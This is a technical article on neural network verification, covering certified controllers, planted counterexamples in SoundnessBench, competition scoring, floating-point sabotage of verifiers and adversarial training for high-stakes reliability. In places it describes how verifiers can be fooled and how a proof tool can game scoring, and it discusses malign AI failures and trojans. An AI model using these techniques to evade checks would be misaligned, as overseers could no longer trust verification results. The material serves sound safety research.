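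The requirement can't hold everywhere if the motor is too weak to recover from some states. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box B of states and a level ρ, and certify only the states in B where V is below ρ. For every state in B, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by enough and the next state is still in B. As a margin, this is

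h(x) = max( V(x) − ρ, min( (1 − κ)V(x) − V(x⁺), r(x⁺) ) ),

where r(x⁺) is the distance from the next state to the nearest side of the box, and negative outside it. A margin of zero has to count as a pass here, because the margin at the target is exactly zero. It is also close to zero around the target, so a proof needs especially tight bounds there.

Unlike the image properties, this property covers a region that training can change. If V is above ρ almost everywhere, the property holds but covers almost no states. Training therefore also has to reward a large certified region.

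### An exact solver in every round

Chang and colleagues (2019) and Dai and colleagues (2021) ran an exact solver throughout training. The solver looks for a state that breaks the condition, training corrects the controller and V at that state, and this repeats until the solver proves that no such state is left. This method, called counterexample-guided synthesis, works like the repair loop described earlier but builds a controller instead of fixing a finished one.

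Chang's group used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution, and Dai's group used mixed-integer programming. According to Yang, Dai and colleagues, the SMT solver could handle only simple controllers, and mixed-integer programming required a piecewise linear approximation of the machine's physics. The two groups handled systems with as many as six state variables, a humanoid and a quadrotor. But *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training took hours and the certified regions were small.

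Later measurements suggest that this was slow because the training loop had to wait for a slow solver in every round. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, gave six finished controllers for systems with two state variables to dReal, the SMT solver that Chang's group had used. Each proof took between 2 minutes and 11 hours, while α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds.

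Li, Zhong and colleagues also found a flaw in Chang's method. It doesn't ensure that the controller's output at the target keeps the machine there, so the target may not be a resting point. A solver can't detect this kind of error if the property it checks omits the requirement.

Exact solvers are still practical on small systems for a single check at the end of training. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to prove the Lyapunov conditions for a system with three state variables, in which the controller holds an iron ball at a set height.

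### PGD in training, a proof afterwards

Gradient search had already worked for training controllers when no proof followed. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, searched for starting states from which a simulated car or quadrotor would leave its planned path. A slower controller that plans ahead then supplied better actions for the states along each failed run. In 44 of 50 tasks, this loop reached a network for which the search found no more violations. On ten quadrotor networks, simulations from 250 random starting states found no violations, while a gradient search with the same number of simulations found between 7 and 47 per network.

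Yang, Dai and colleagues combined a cheap search with a proof. Their training repeats these steps, with a box that starts small and grows:

1. Use PGD to find the lowest value of V on the edge of the box, and set ρ somewhat above it.
2. Run PGD from many random states in the box, and add the worst violations to a growing list.
3. Train the controller and V on the whole list. Extra terms in the loss draw chosen states into the certified region and keep the weights small, which makes the later proof easier.

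The verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs only after training. It runs several times with different values of ρ to narrow down the highest one for which it can prove the property.

The main argument for this method is its speed. PGD needs only gradients, and a graphics processor can run it on a large batch of states at once, whereas a solver may take minutes to return one counterexample. The search doesn't have to be exhaustive, because the verifier checks the result. Training took between 7 and 13 minutes for each of the five systems with published times. Yang, Dai and colleagues also obtained the first such proofs for neural controllers that don't have access to the full state, including a pendulum whose controller observes only the angle and a quadrotor that relies on lidar, a laser distance sensor. In these cases another network estimates the state, and the proof has to cover its possible errors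 too.

PGD does not fully explain this success, because Yang, Dai and colleagues also changed the property. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, even at states from which the machine can't recover. When the team trained its quadrotor controllers under this stricter requirement, PGD always found more counterexamples, so no proof was possible.

The older approach also certified a smaller region than it could have. Suppose a system moves 10% closer to the target at each step, the box is a square centred on the target, and V is the squared distance to the target. Every starting point in the square leads to the target, but the older approach certifies only the largest circle that fits inside, which covers 79% of the square's area.

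### Training on the verifier's bounds

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, object that correcting individual states does not tighten the verifier's bounds. In their main example, the lidar quadrotor, training with PGD took 7.5 minutes but the proof took 8.9 hours.

Their method, CT-BaB, applies certified training to controllers. A single bound for the whole box would be far too loose, so CT-BaB splits the box as training proceeds:

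1. Cut the box into a grid of tens of thousands of subregions.
2. Compute a bound on the worst violation in each subregion, and train the controller and V to lower these bounds. A PGD term with a small weight helps to remove the obvious counterexamples.
3. After each pass through the subregions, halve those whose bound still allows a violation. Cut each one along the coordinate that gives the lowest loss.
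4. When training ends, give the list of subregions to α,β-CROWN, which splits them further where necessary.

Network B from the first section shows how splitting helps. Certified training on the whole interval would needlessly make its dents shallower. If the interval is split at 0, the bounds on both halves are above zero, so training has nothing to correct.

For the quadrotor without lidar, the list grew from 46,336 subregions to 29 million. The training bounds proved 95.6% of them, and α,β-CROWN proved the rest. The table compares the two methods using the times and region sizes Shi and colleagues report. It gives the size of each certified region as a percentage of the volume of CT-BaB's box.

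| System | State variables | PGD: training | PGD: proof | PGD: region (%) | CT-BaB: training | CT-BaB: proof | CT-BaB: region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min | 33 s | 42 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 88 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 12.4 min | 39 s | 51 | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 58 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 7.3 min | 94 s | 27 | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 52 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 0.06 | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.0 |
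| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 0.0007 | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 0.11 |

The proofs are much faster with CT-BaB, even though they cover larger regions. This supports the objection that removing counterexamples one at a time doesn't make a network easy to verify. But CT-BaB also moves much of the work into training. PGD took less total time for training and verification on the quadrotor without lidar (1.2 hours against 1.5) and on the pendulum with only its angle observed. CT-BaB's clearest saving was on the lidar quadrotor, where it cut the total from 9.0 hours to 2.8.

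Part of that saving comes from the list of subregions. Without the list, α,β-CROWN had not finished the proof for the lidar quadrotor after 12 hours, which is longer than the proof took for the PGD-trained controller and its much smaller region. For the quadrotor without lidar, the proof took 144 seconds without the list, so in that case the trained networks themselves were easier to verify.

### A better starting point

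Li, Zhong and colleagues reran both methods with five random seeds each, along with a new method of their own. Two of them had also worked on CT-BaB. The table gives the average volume of the certified region, with the share of successful runs in brackets. Volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | PGD | CT-BaB | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 71 (100%) | 488 (80%) | 2,947 (100%) |
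| Pendulum, weak motor | 217 (60%) | 306 (40%) | 1,169 (100%) |
| Path, wide steering range | 24.1 (100%) | 15.3 (60%) | 122 (100%) |
| Path, narrow steering range | 14.9 (100%) | 12.5 (100%) | 73.8 (100%) |
| Quadrotor | 2.3 (100%) | 44.5 (80%) | 6.6 million (100%, no full proof) |

CT-BaB again did much better than PGD on the quadrotor, but it certified smaller regions on both path-following tasks and failed more often on four of the five systems. The results also vary a lot between training runs. The PGD-trained network in the earlier comparison had a region of size 239 for the pendulum with a strong motor, while the new runs averaged 71.

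The new method also uses PGD to find counterexamples, but only after a first stage produces a nearly working controller. This stage trains V towards a function that is 0 at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. The function sums the machine's distance from the target over its whole future and maps the total to between 0 and 1. PGD chooses training states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. Random states would work poorly because the final region for a cart balancing a pole fills less than 1% of the box. The box grows to include the states that successful trajectories pass through.

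The cart-pole system needed both training stages. With only the PGD stage, every run failed every test, so PGD was not enough to train from scratch. With only the first stage, all simulated trajectories reached the target, but PGD still found violations of the Lyapunov condition. With both stages, α,β-CROWN proved the property in all five runs.

Even if the search during training takes little compute, the proof can still take a lot. For the cart with the pole, one proof took 21 hours. These controllers act continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so the verifier has to bound the slope of V along the machine's motion, which is harder than comparing two values of V. For the systems with six state variables, Li, Zhong and colleagues had to rely on a strong PGD search that found no counterexamples, instead of a proof. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a longer PGD search with more restarts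 often still found violations, although a million simulated trajectories all reached the target. As in the pendulum example, V can rise at some states even when the controller works. But the simulations can't rule out a failure from an untested starting state.

Work from 2026 still uses both approaches. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* presents counterexample-guided training and certified training as alternatives. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which covers systems whose behaviour depends on a changing parameter, also trains in two stages. The first stage searches for counterexamples until fewer than 1% of the states it checks violate the condition and the list of counterexamples has not grown for 100 rounds.

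### When the verifier supplies the last counterexamples

Many controllers have to avoid something, such as an obstacle, but need not come to rest. Let c(x) be positive when state x breaks the safety rule. The value function V(x) is the highest value that c reaches from x onwards, so the machine stays safe forever from any state where V is zero or below. Computing such functions is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. A neural network can only approximate V, so a proof must show that every state the network rates as safe obeys the rule now and leads to a next state that the network also rates as safe.

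Yang, Hu and colleagues first train an approximate V, then use a gradient search to find counterexamples in large batches and correct them. When the search stops finding any, a mixed-integer solver attempts the proof. If the solver finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data and resume the gradient search. They tested this on nine tasks. Training times in the table include failed attempts at a proof but not the initial training, and the last column shows how many of the truly safe states the final network rates as safe.

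| Task | State variables | Solver runs | Training (s) | Final proof (s) | Safe states covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 1 | 29 | 0.5 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 31 | 3.9 | 96 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1 | 175 | 12 | 91 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 4 | 185 | 1.4 | 75 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 1 | 55 | 2.9 | 91 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 1 | 83 | 172 | 40 |
| Point mass | 4 | 4 | 322 | 48 | 59 |
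| Robot dog | 5 | 2 | 334 | 312 | 87 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 15 | 854 | 5.5 | 40 |

On five of the nine tasks, the search was enough and the first attempt at a proof succeeded. On the other four, the solver found counterexamples after the search had stopped finding any. This happened 14 times in a row for the robot arm. Training with the search alone would have ended with an invalid network on those four tasks.

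These results also depended on a search designed for the problem. A counterexample to the second condition is a state that the network rates as safe but that leads to one it rates as unsafe, so it usually lies near the edge of the safe set. Standard PGD moves straight to the edge and gets stuck, because any further step would leave the set. Yang, Hu and colleagues redirect the step so that the search moves along the edge. For the cart with the pole, this reduced training from 4,590 seconds to 83. For the robot arm, the standard search didn't lead to a proof within the limit of 100,000 rounds.

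Correcting counterexamples can also shrink the safe set, because the easiest way to correct one is to stop rating that state as safe. Without a countermeasure, the robot arm's safe set disappeared. The remedy was to look for states outside the set that obey the rule and enter the set at the next step, and train the network to include them.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also made their networks easier to verify without training on bounds. During the initial training, they penalized the network when two nearby states switched on different ReLUs, which leaves it with fewer linear pieces. The quadrotor proof then took 2.9 seconds, whereas the task exceeded its two-hour limit without the penalty. With ordinary weight decay, which keeps the weights small, the proof took 141 seconds. Shi and colleagues are right that correcting single states doesn't make a proof easy, but on small networks a simple penalty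 can do much of what certified training does.

The mixed-integer solver requires the whole problem to be piecewise linear. For most of the nine tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the physics or the safety rule with small networks trained to approximate them. Their proofs hold for these approximations, and a real machine may behave differently.

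## Can counterexamples show that a proof tool is wrong?

When a verifier reports a violation, it supplies a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once, but when it reports a proof, it usually supplies only the verdict. If the verifier's code contains a mistake, that verdict may be false, and the most direct way for an outsider to show this is to find a counterexample. Failing to find one doesn't show that the proof is right, because a counterexample may exist but be hard to find.

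In the 2023 verification competition, the developers of α,β-CROWN contributed a set of questions about vision transformers, image networks with the same basic design as language models. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, and another verifier, Marabou, reported a proof for every one. Zhou and colleagues write that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The set left out images for which PGD had found a counterexample, which were the ones most likely to expose a false proof.

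### Hiding a counterexample on purpose

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on properties known to be violated. Zimmermann and colleagues had planted counterexamples to test searches, so a good search should find them. Those in SoundnessBench must be ones that good searches miss, because most verifiers search for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if that search fails.

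For each network, the construction goes like this:

1. Draw 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, and give each a random label, 0 or 1. Around each input, put a box with a half-width ε of 0.2 or 0.5, so that no two boxes overlap.
2. In ten of the boxes, pick a point x* near a corner, by moving every coordinate up or down by at least 98% of ε. This point will be the counterexample. The other ten boxes get none, so that developers can't assume that every property is false.
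3. Train the network on the sum of two losses. One makes the network wrong at the ten planted points, and the other makes it right everywhere else in the boxes.

With h for the margin, the loss at a planted point is

max(0, h(x*) + 0.01).

This loss reaches zero once the margin falls to −0.01, and then it stops pushing the margin lower. The usual cross-entropy loss has no such limit, so it keeps lowering the margin at the planted point, which makes the counterexample easier for PGD to find. Zhou and colleagues trained four kinds of network five times each, with and without the limit. On average, between 5.8 and 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden with the limit, compared with at most 1.2 without it.

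The other loss comes from adversarial training, using PGD with up to 150 starts of 150 steps. Adversarial training normally discards each PGD result after one use, but here correcting the network at a new point often undid the correction at an old one. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the last 300 PGD results for each input and trained on all of them together. When they kept only the last one or the last ten, no counterexample stayed hidden.

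After training, they attacked every box with AutoAttack and with PGD, this time using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each. They kept a planted counterexample only if these attacks found nothing in its box, which left 206 of the 260 planted in 26 networks. In each of those 206 boxes, PGD had missed a known counterexample in up to five million steps.

The planted points are hard to find because the network is wrong only very close to them. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted point to the nearest input that the network classifies correctly, using two networks. It averaged 0.00026 for the network with an ε of 0.5 and 0.00073 for the one with an ε of 0.2. In network A, where the region has a half-width of 1, this distance is 0.008.

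### Which verifiers reported false proofs?

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per question. Three of them reported proofs of properties that had a planted counterexample. The table lists the networks on which this happened. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, it shows results for the versions that split on neurons.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs, α,β-CROWN | False proofs, NeuralSAT | False proofs, Marabou (2023 version) |
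|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The false proofs for the pooling networks all came from one error in how the library auto_LiRPA handled average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of each window. With a window of three numbers, the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes 2, 3, 4 if the window moves one place at a time. If it moves three places at a time, only the first window fits and the output is 2. The library always computed bounds as if the window moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds and gave no warning.

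α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT rely on the same library, auto_LiRPA, so they made the same mistake on the same questions. Someone comparing the two would have taken their agreement as confirmation. Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases with the library's developers, who fixed the error, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its exchange with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

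PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs. This means little for the networks in the table, because neither tool could handle the transformers or prove anything about the pooling networks, even for boxes without a planted counterexample. The results are more reassuring for plain ReLU networks, which contained 137 of the counterexamples. No verifier reported a false proof for any of these, even though every verifier proved some of the networks' other properties.

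SoundnessBench can miss serious bugs, as Zhou and colleagues found when they deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four networks. In one experiment, they shrank the input box and the bounds inside the network. Shrinking the box by just over 2% excludes the planted point, so the verifier checks the wrong region. But the first false proof appeared only when they shrank the box and bounds by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. With less shrinking, the bounds were presumably still too loose for a proof within the time limit.

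In the other experiment, the verifiers dropped some of the pieces that branch and bound creates, without checking them. The first false proof appeared when they dropped 38% to 45% of the pieces. Each cut makes two pieces, so a verifier that drops half of them keeps one per cut on average and soon has none left, whatever the network. A verifier with a bug that loses one piece in five could easily pass this test. A false proof on SoundnessBench establishes that a verifier has a bug, but finding no false proofs is much weaker evidence that it has none.

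One can also look for counterexamples to the bounds instead of the property. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT, a 2026 competition entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside the network lie within its computed bounds. A single value outside its bounds reveals a bug, even if the property is true. This check would probably have caught the pooling error, although sampling can miss an error that affects few inputs.

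### How the competition settles disagreements

Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), an incorrect answer loses a tool 150 points, enough to cancel 15 correct answers. The penalty was the same the year before. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If it does, the tools that reported a proof are penalised. If no tool can produce one, the organisers count the proof as correct.

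The organisers check counterexamples by running the network themselves, with a fixed version of one program, and ignore the output values that the tool submitted. Until 2026, they accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Suppose the lowest margin in a region is 0.00005. The property is true, but a tool could have submitted the input with that margin as a counterexample, and its acceptance would have contradicted a correct proof. Under the 2026 rule, near misses no longer count against a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding in their own run of the network can still decide borderline cases.

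Many incorrect results are invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate produced 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results in the main track in 2026, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

The rules penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, so a tool that guesses "proved" gains points on average as long as rivals refute fewer than one guess in 16. SobolBox comes close to this strategy. It searches for the network's extreme outputs and reports a proof if none that it finds violates the property. Its developer calls this method unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs in 2026 and had only two incorrect results. On a set of questions about image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any real verifier.

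The 2026 competition also included the vision transformer questions. ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition can't confirm this, as it couldn't in Marabou's case. ACT had ten incorrect results on other sets. α,β-CROWN's developers, who contributed the questions, warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

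Two other sets were built so that some or all of the answers are known. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as ReLU networks, half of them with a solution and half without. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. The other is a new version of SoundnessBench, with 60 questions about two networks:

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
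| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's plain PGD search found none of the counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN's developers also contributed this set, so they knew what kind of counterexample to expect. When a tool finds the counterexample, it never attempts the false proof, so the test can't reveal errors in its proof method. The test therefore becomes less useful as searches improve, and Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks against each stronger search.

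Ladner and colleagues don't say whether the nine incorrect results were false proofs or faulty counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result was probably a faulty counterexample, because no tool found a valid counterexample for that question that could have refuted a proof. NeuralSAT's eight could be either. The organisers are considering using the known answers to score such questions in future competitions.

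### When the computer rounds

Even a verifier without bugs can prove a property that fails in practice. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format has no way to store 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. Consider the sum

d = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

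If the computer calculates d from left to right, d is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If it does the subtraction first, d is 1 in both.

Changing network B's margin from h(x) to h(x) − 1 + d has no effect in exact arithmetic, where d is 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the network still has the property. But when d is computed from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, it is 0. Since h is never above 1, the new margin is then never above zero, and every input is a counterexample.

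Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such sums into a network for MNIST digits. One version labeled 98.11% of the digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version was sensitive to the order in which the computer adds numbers. That order can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. With the same software on a graphics processor, this version labeled 0.11% of the digits correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

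They then tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on five such networks. A verifier passed on a network if it did not prove robustness for any of 100 digits. All eight failed on the networks that respond to precision and on the hardest of the three that respond to order.

Many verifiers try to allow for rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This covers the rounding errors that arise when numbers are added in the verifier's order, but not in every other order. The hardest network contains a sum of 512 ones, followed by a huge number and its negative. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with the huge number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

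Two earlier attacks from 2021 work in fewer cases. Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes rounding errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, it worked against three verifiers that use such solvers but none that rely on bounds alone. The attack by Jia and Rinard works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

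All these attacks require someone to tamper with the network or choose the inputs. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so it matters mainly where the margin is close to zero. But Szász and colleagues cite a study that produced misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations.

A search for counterexamples avoids the problem if it runs on the deployed system, because a wrong label there is a real failure. In the sabotaged MNIST network, almost any digit would reveal the sabotage. But if the order of operations varies between runs, an input that passes the test can still fail later.

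Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem. They expect a workable one to require a system that always computes in the same order, so that the verifier can reproduce each step and its rounding. Another option is arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places, since its rounding errors have a known limit. A third option is to verify the program code that runs the network, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that tools for this don't scale well to large networks. PyRAT's developers described their tool as sound under floating-point arithmetic in Kaulen and colleagues' account of the 2025 competition, but in 2026 they said this only of its version for ordinary processors, not graphics processors.

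### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it. For network B, the proof would list the two halves of the interval, a lower bound for each (0.2 and 0.1), and the calculation behind each bound. The checker confirms that the halves cover the whole interval and that each calculation is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cut.

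For a piece on which every ReLU stays on one side of zero, the calculation can be very short. Suppose a counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

2x − y ≤ 0, y − x ≤ 0, 1 − x ≤ 0.

Adding the conditions gives 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible, so no counterexample exists on this piece. In general, the verifier has to multiply each condition by a suitable number before adding them to get a contradiction. Finding these multipliers can take a long time, but the checker only has to multiply and add. It can do this with exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier's solver can't make the checker accept a false proof.

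Some verifiers already produce such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is to require them from every entrant. Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing methods work only with particular verifiers, so most others can't be tested this way. Proofs can also be very long, because the checker needs a calculation for every piece and branch and bound can create millions of them.

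The checker also has to interpret the network correctly. If it takes its description of a pooling layer from the same faulty library as the verifier, it will accept the same false proof. And a correct proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. A checker would rightly accept the proof for the altered version of network B, although that network fails on every input in 32-bit arithmetic.

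## What can be claimed when no proof is possible?

The 2026 verification competition included one set of questions about language. Ladner and colleagues describe a small network with 128 ReLUs that sorts sentences into two classes. Its input is a list of 30 numbers computed for each sentence with an existing model, Sentence-BERT. The input region is the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and a set of computer-generated rewordings. Two tools settled all 1,080 questions. However, each proof covers only the small network, not Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording of the same sentence can fall outside the box.

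The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, while large language models have billions. A property such as "never gives dangerous advice" is also hard to write as a formula. So developers of these models mostly have to search for failures, and they need to know what they can claim when a search finds none.

### An adversary that finds nothing

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out this problem for systems that could quickly do irreversible damage, where good average performance is not enough. The natural remedy is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophic failures. If the adversary eventually finds none, the developers can hope that none are left, but they have no proof.

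Christiano's example is a system whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year has about 2²⁵ seconds, so a year of searching finds roughly the first 25 failures. A thousand times as much searching finds only ten more. If using the system then amounts to a million times as much searching as the testers did, users will find about 20 failures that the testers missed. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a law. But Christiano thinks some such gap is inevitable, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

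Christiano does not ask testers to remove every mistake. He calls a failure benign when a system meets an unfamiliar situation and handles it badly, and malign when the system stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. He hopes that malign failures are rarer and easier to rule out, though he grants that the line between the two is not always sharp. For example, a system might make a slightly wrong guess about what people want and then search for the plan that best satisfies that guess. This small error would lead it to pursue the wrong goal competently.

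### Helping the adversary

Christiano proposed several ways to make the adversary's job easier, one of which uses interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. Interpretability could direct the adversary to likely failures. It could also relax the task, so that the adversary only has to make the system reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. He argues that training makes part of a network competent only if that part is active on the training data, and that a malign failure needs competence, so it has to use parts of the network that researchers can observe on ordinary inputs.

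Training on what such tools reveal is risky because it may remove the failures that people can understand and leave the others. Christiano recommends that developers treat a discovered catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they trust their tools a great deal.

Another proposal is to let the adversary set some of the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of only choosing an input. The adversary should be able to cause any failure that a real input could cause, but its freedom must be limited, because with too much it can make any network fail. In networks A and B from the first section, the margin is 1 minus the depths of two dents, and no input lies in both dents. An adversary that can set both dents to full depth at once reaches a margin of −1 on A and −0.7 on B. Network A does have a counterexample, but network B has none,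 so its negative margin is a false alarm.

### Proof as the dual of search

This extra freedom also connects search to proof. An adversary searches for one input on which the system fails. The dual task is to list all inputs and check that the system doesn't fail on any of them. The work for both tasks grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. Christiano observes that allowing the adversary more kinds of attack can make the list much shorter.

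The earlier branch-and-bound proof for network B is an example. The cut at 0 leaves only one dent in each half, and the margin stays above zero even if an adversary sets that dent to its full depth everywhere. The list therefore has two entries instead of infinitely many.

In general, let Z be a set of internal states that includes every state an input in the region C can produce. Then

lowest margin over Z ≤ lowest margin over C.

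If Z includes every reachable state, a positive lower bound on the margin over all of Z proves that no input in C brings the margin to zero or below. A gradient search inside Z that finds no state with a margin of zero or below does not establish that bound, so it is no more a proof than a failed search over inputs.

### Could anyone recognise success?

Critics of Christiano's proposals accepted that a well-informed adversary might find every failure, but objected that developers would also need a strong argument that it had, since a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. Interpretability has the same difficulty, because developers would have to know that their tools reveal every kind of failure in a form they understand.

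Proof avoids this difficulty but requires a specification. One could use a trusted overseer's judgment, or a model of it, instead of a formula. The critics expected a proof to need orders of magnitude more of these judgments than training does. One reply is that this depends on the property. Verification might add little work if the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some network close to any given one has it, and if the main task takes up most of the network's capacity. Robustness to small image changes is not that easy to satisfy, since ordinary training on CIFAR-10 left a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Whether avoiding malign failures is easier remains an open question.

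### Two attempts to help the search

Ziegler and colleagues tried the basic approach in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They wanted to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in deployment, and used injuries in stories as a simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model proposed continuations of a story, and a classifier had to reject any in which somebody got injured. People searched for injuries that the classifier missed, software paraphrased the examples they found, and people then rewrote more text with the help of a tool. The researchers trained the classifier on the results of each round.

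Training did not reduce the classifier's performance on ordinary examples. Afterwards, contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. This is progress, but people could still find a failure in under an hour, so the classifier was far from the goal. In Christiano's example, where each failure takes twice as long to find as the last, removing a single failure would also double the search time.

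Latent adversarial training puts the idea of controlling activations into practice. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes how it divides a network into an early part f and a later part g, so that the output for an input x is g(f(x)). The search then looks for a small change d to the numbers that f passes on to g, and training lowers the loss under the worst change it finds:

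min over the weights of the mean of [ max over small d of L(g(f(x) + d), y) ].

The method could help with failures the developers have not thought of, because nobody has to produce an input that triggers the failure. This depends on different inputs leading to similar internal states. A targeted version steers the changes to internal states towards particular harmful behaviours.

Casper and colleagues tested the method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). In image, text classification and text generation tasks, it made models more robust to failures without using examples that trigger them. These failures included new attacks and trojans, which are behaviours planted during training that appear only when the input contains a trigger. But they also found cases where training for robustness made a model less robust to new kinds of failure.

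These improvements support latent adversarial training as a way to reduce failures, but unlike the dual argument, they provide no certificate. The allowed changes form a small region around states the network has already produced, so a real input may lead to a state outside it. The search within that region uses gradients, so it can also miss the worst change there.

### When a failed search carries weight

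A counterexample found by search needs no supporting theory. Nugent and Deng ran CMA-ES on three large vision models that their team had not trained, using the generated scenes described earlier.

| Model and task | Median error | Worst error found |
|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2, direction of a surface | 22.2 degrees | 82.8 degrees |
| SAM 3, marking a chair among other objects | 0.0029 loss per pixel | 0.79 loss per pixel |
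| SAM 3D Body, locating joints | 68 mm | 1,020 mm |

The last result took 100,000 tries and the others a million. The models had never trained on such scenes, which may explain some of the errors, but each error is a failure that anyone can reproduce.

A failed search rules out counterexamples only among the inputs it tried, unless some other fact extends the result to nearby inputs. For network B, the limit on its slope does this, because its graph is never steeper than 18. Suppose a tester divides the interval from −1 to 1 into 200 equal cells and tests the centre of each. Every input is then within 0.005 of a tested one, so its margin can be at most 18 × 0.005 = 0.09 lower than the margin there. Every tested margin is above 0.1, which proves that the property holds on the whole interval. For a network with five input variables, the same spacing would take 200⁵ tests, or 320 billion.

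*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) derives a similar condition for text. Its example is FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. A paraphrase is allowed if a second model places it within a distance η of the original sentence. The theory describes the paraphrases near a sentence by q coordinates and assumes that both models respond linearly to small changes.

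The paper's covering condition requires every point in the ball of radius η − δ around the sentence to be within δ of some candidate that the search tried. If this holds and none of the candidates changes the label, then no paraphrase within η − 2δ of the sentence changes it either. In that case, with δ at 5% of η, a failed search certifies 90% of the original distance.

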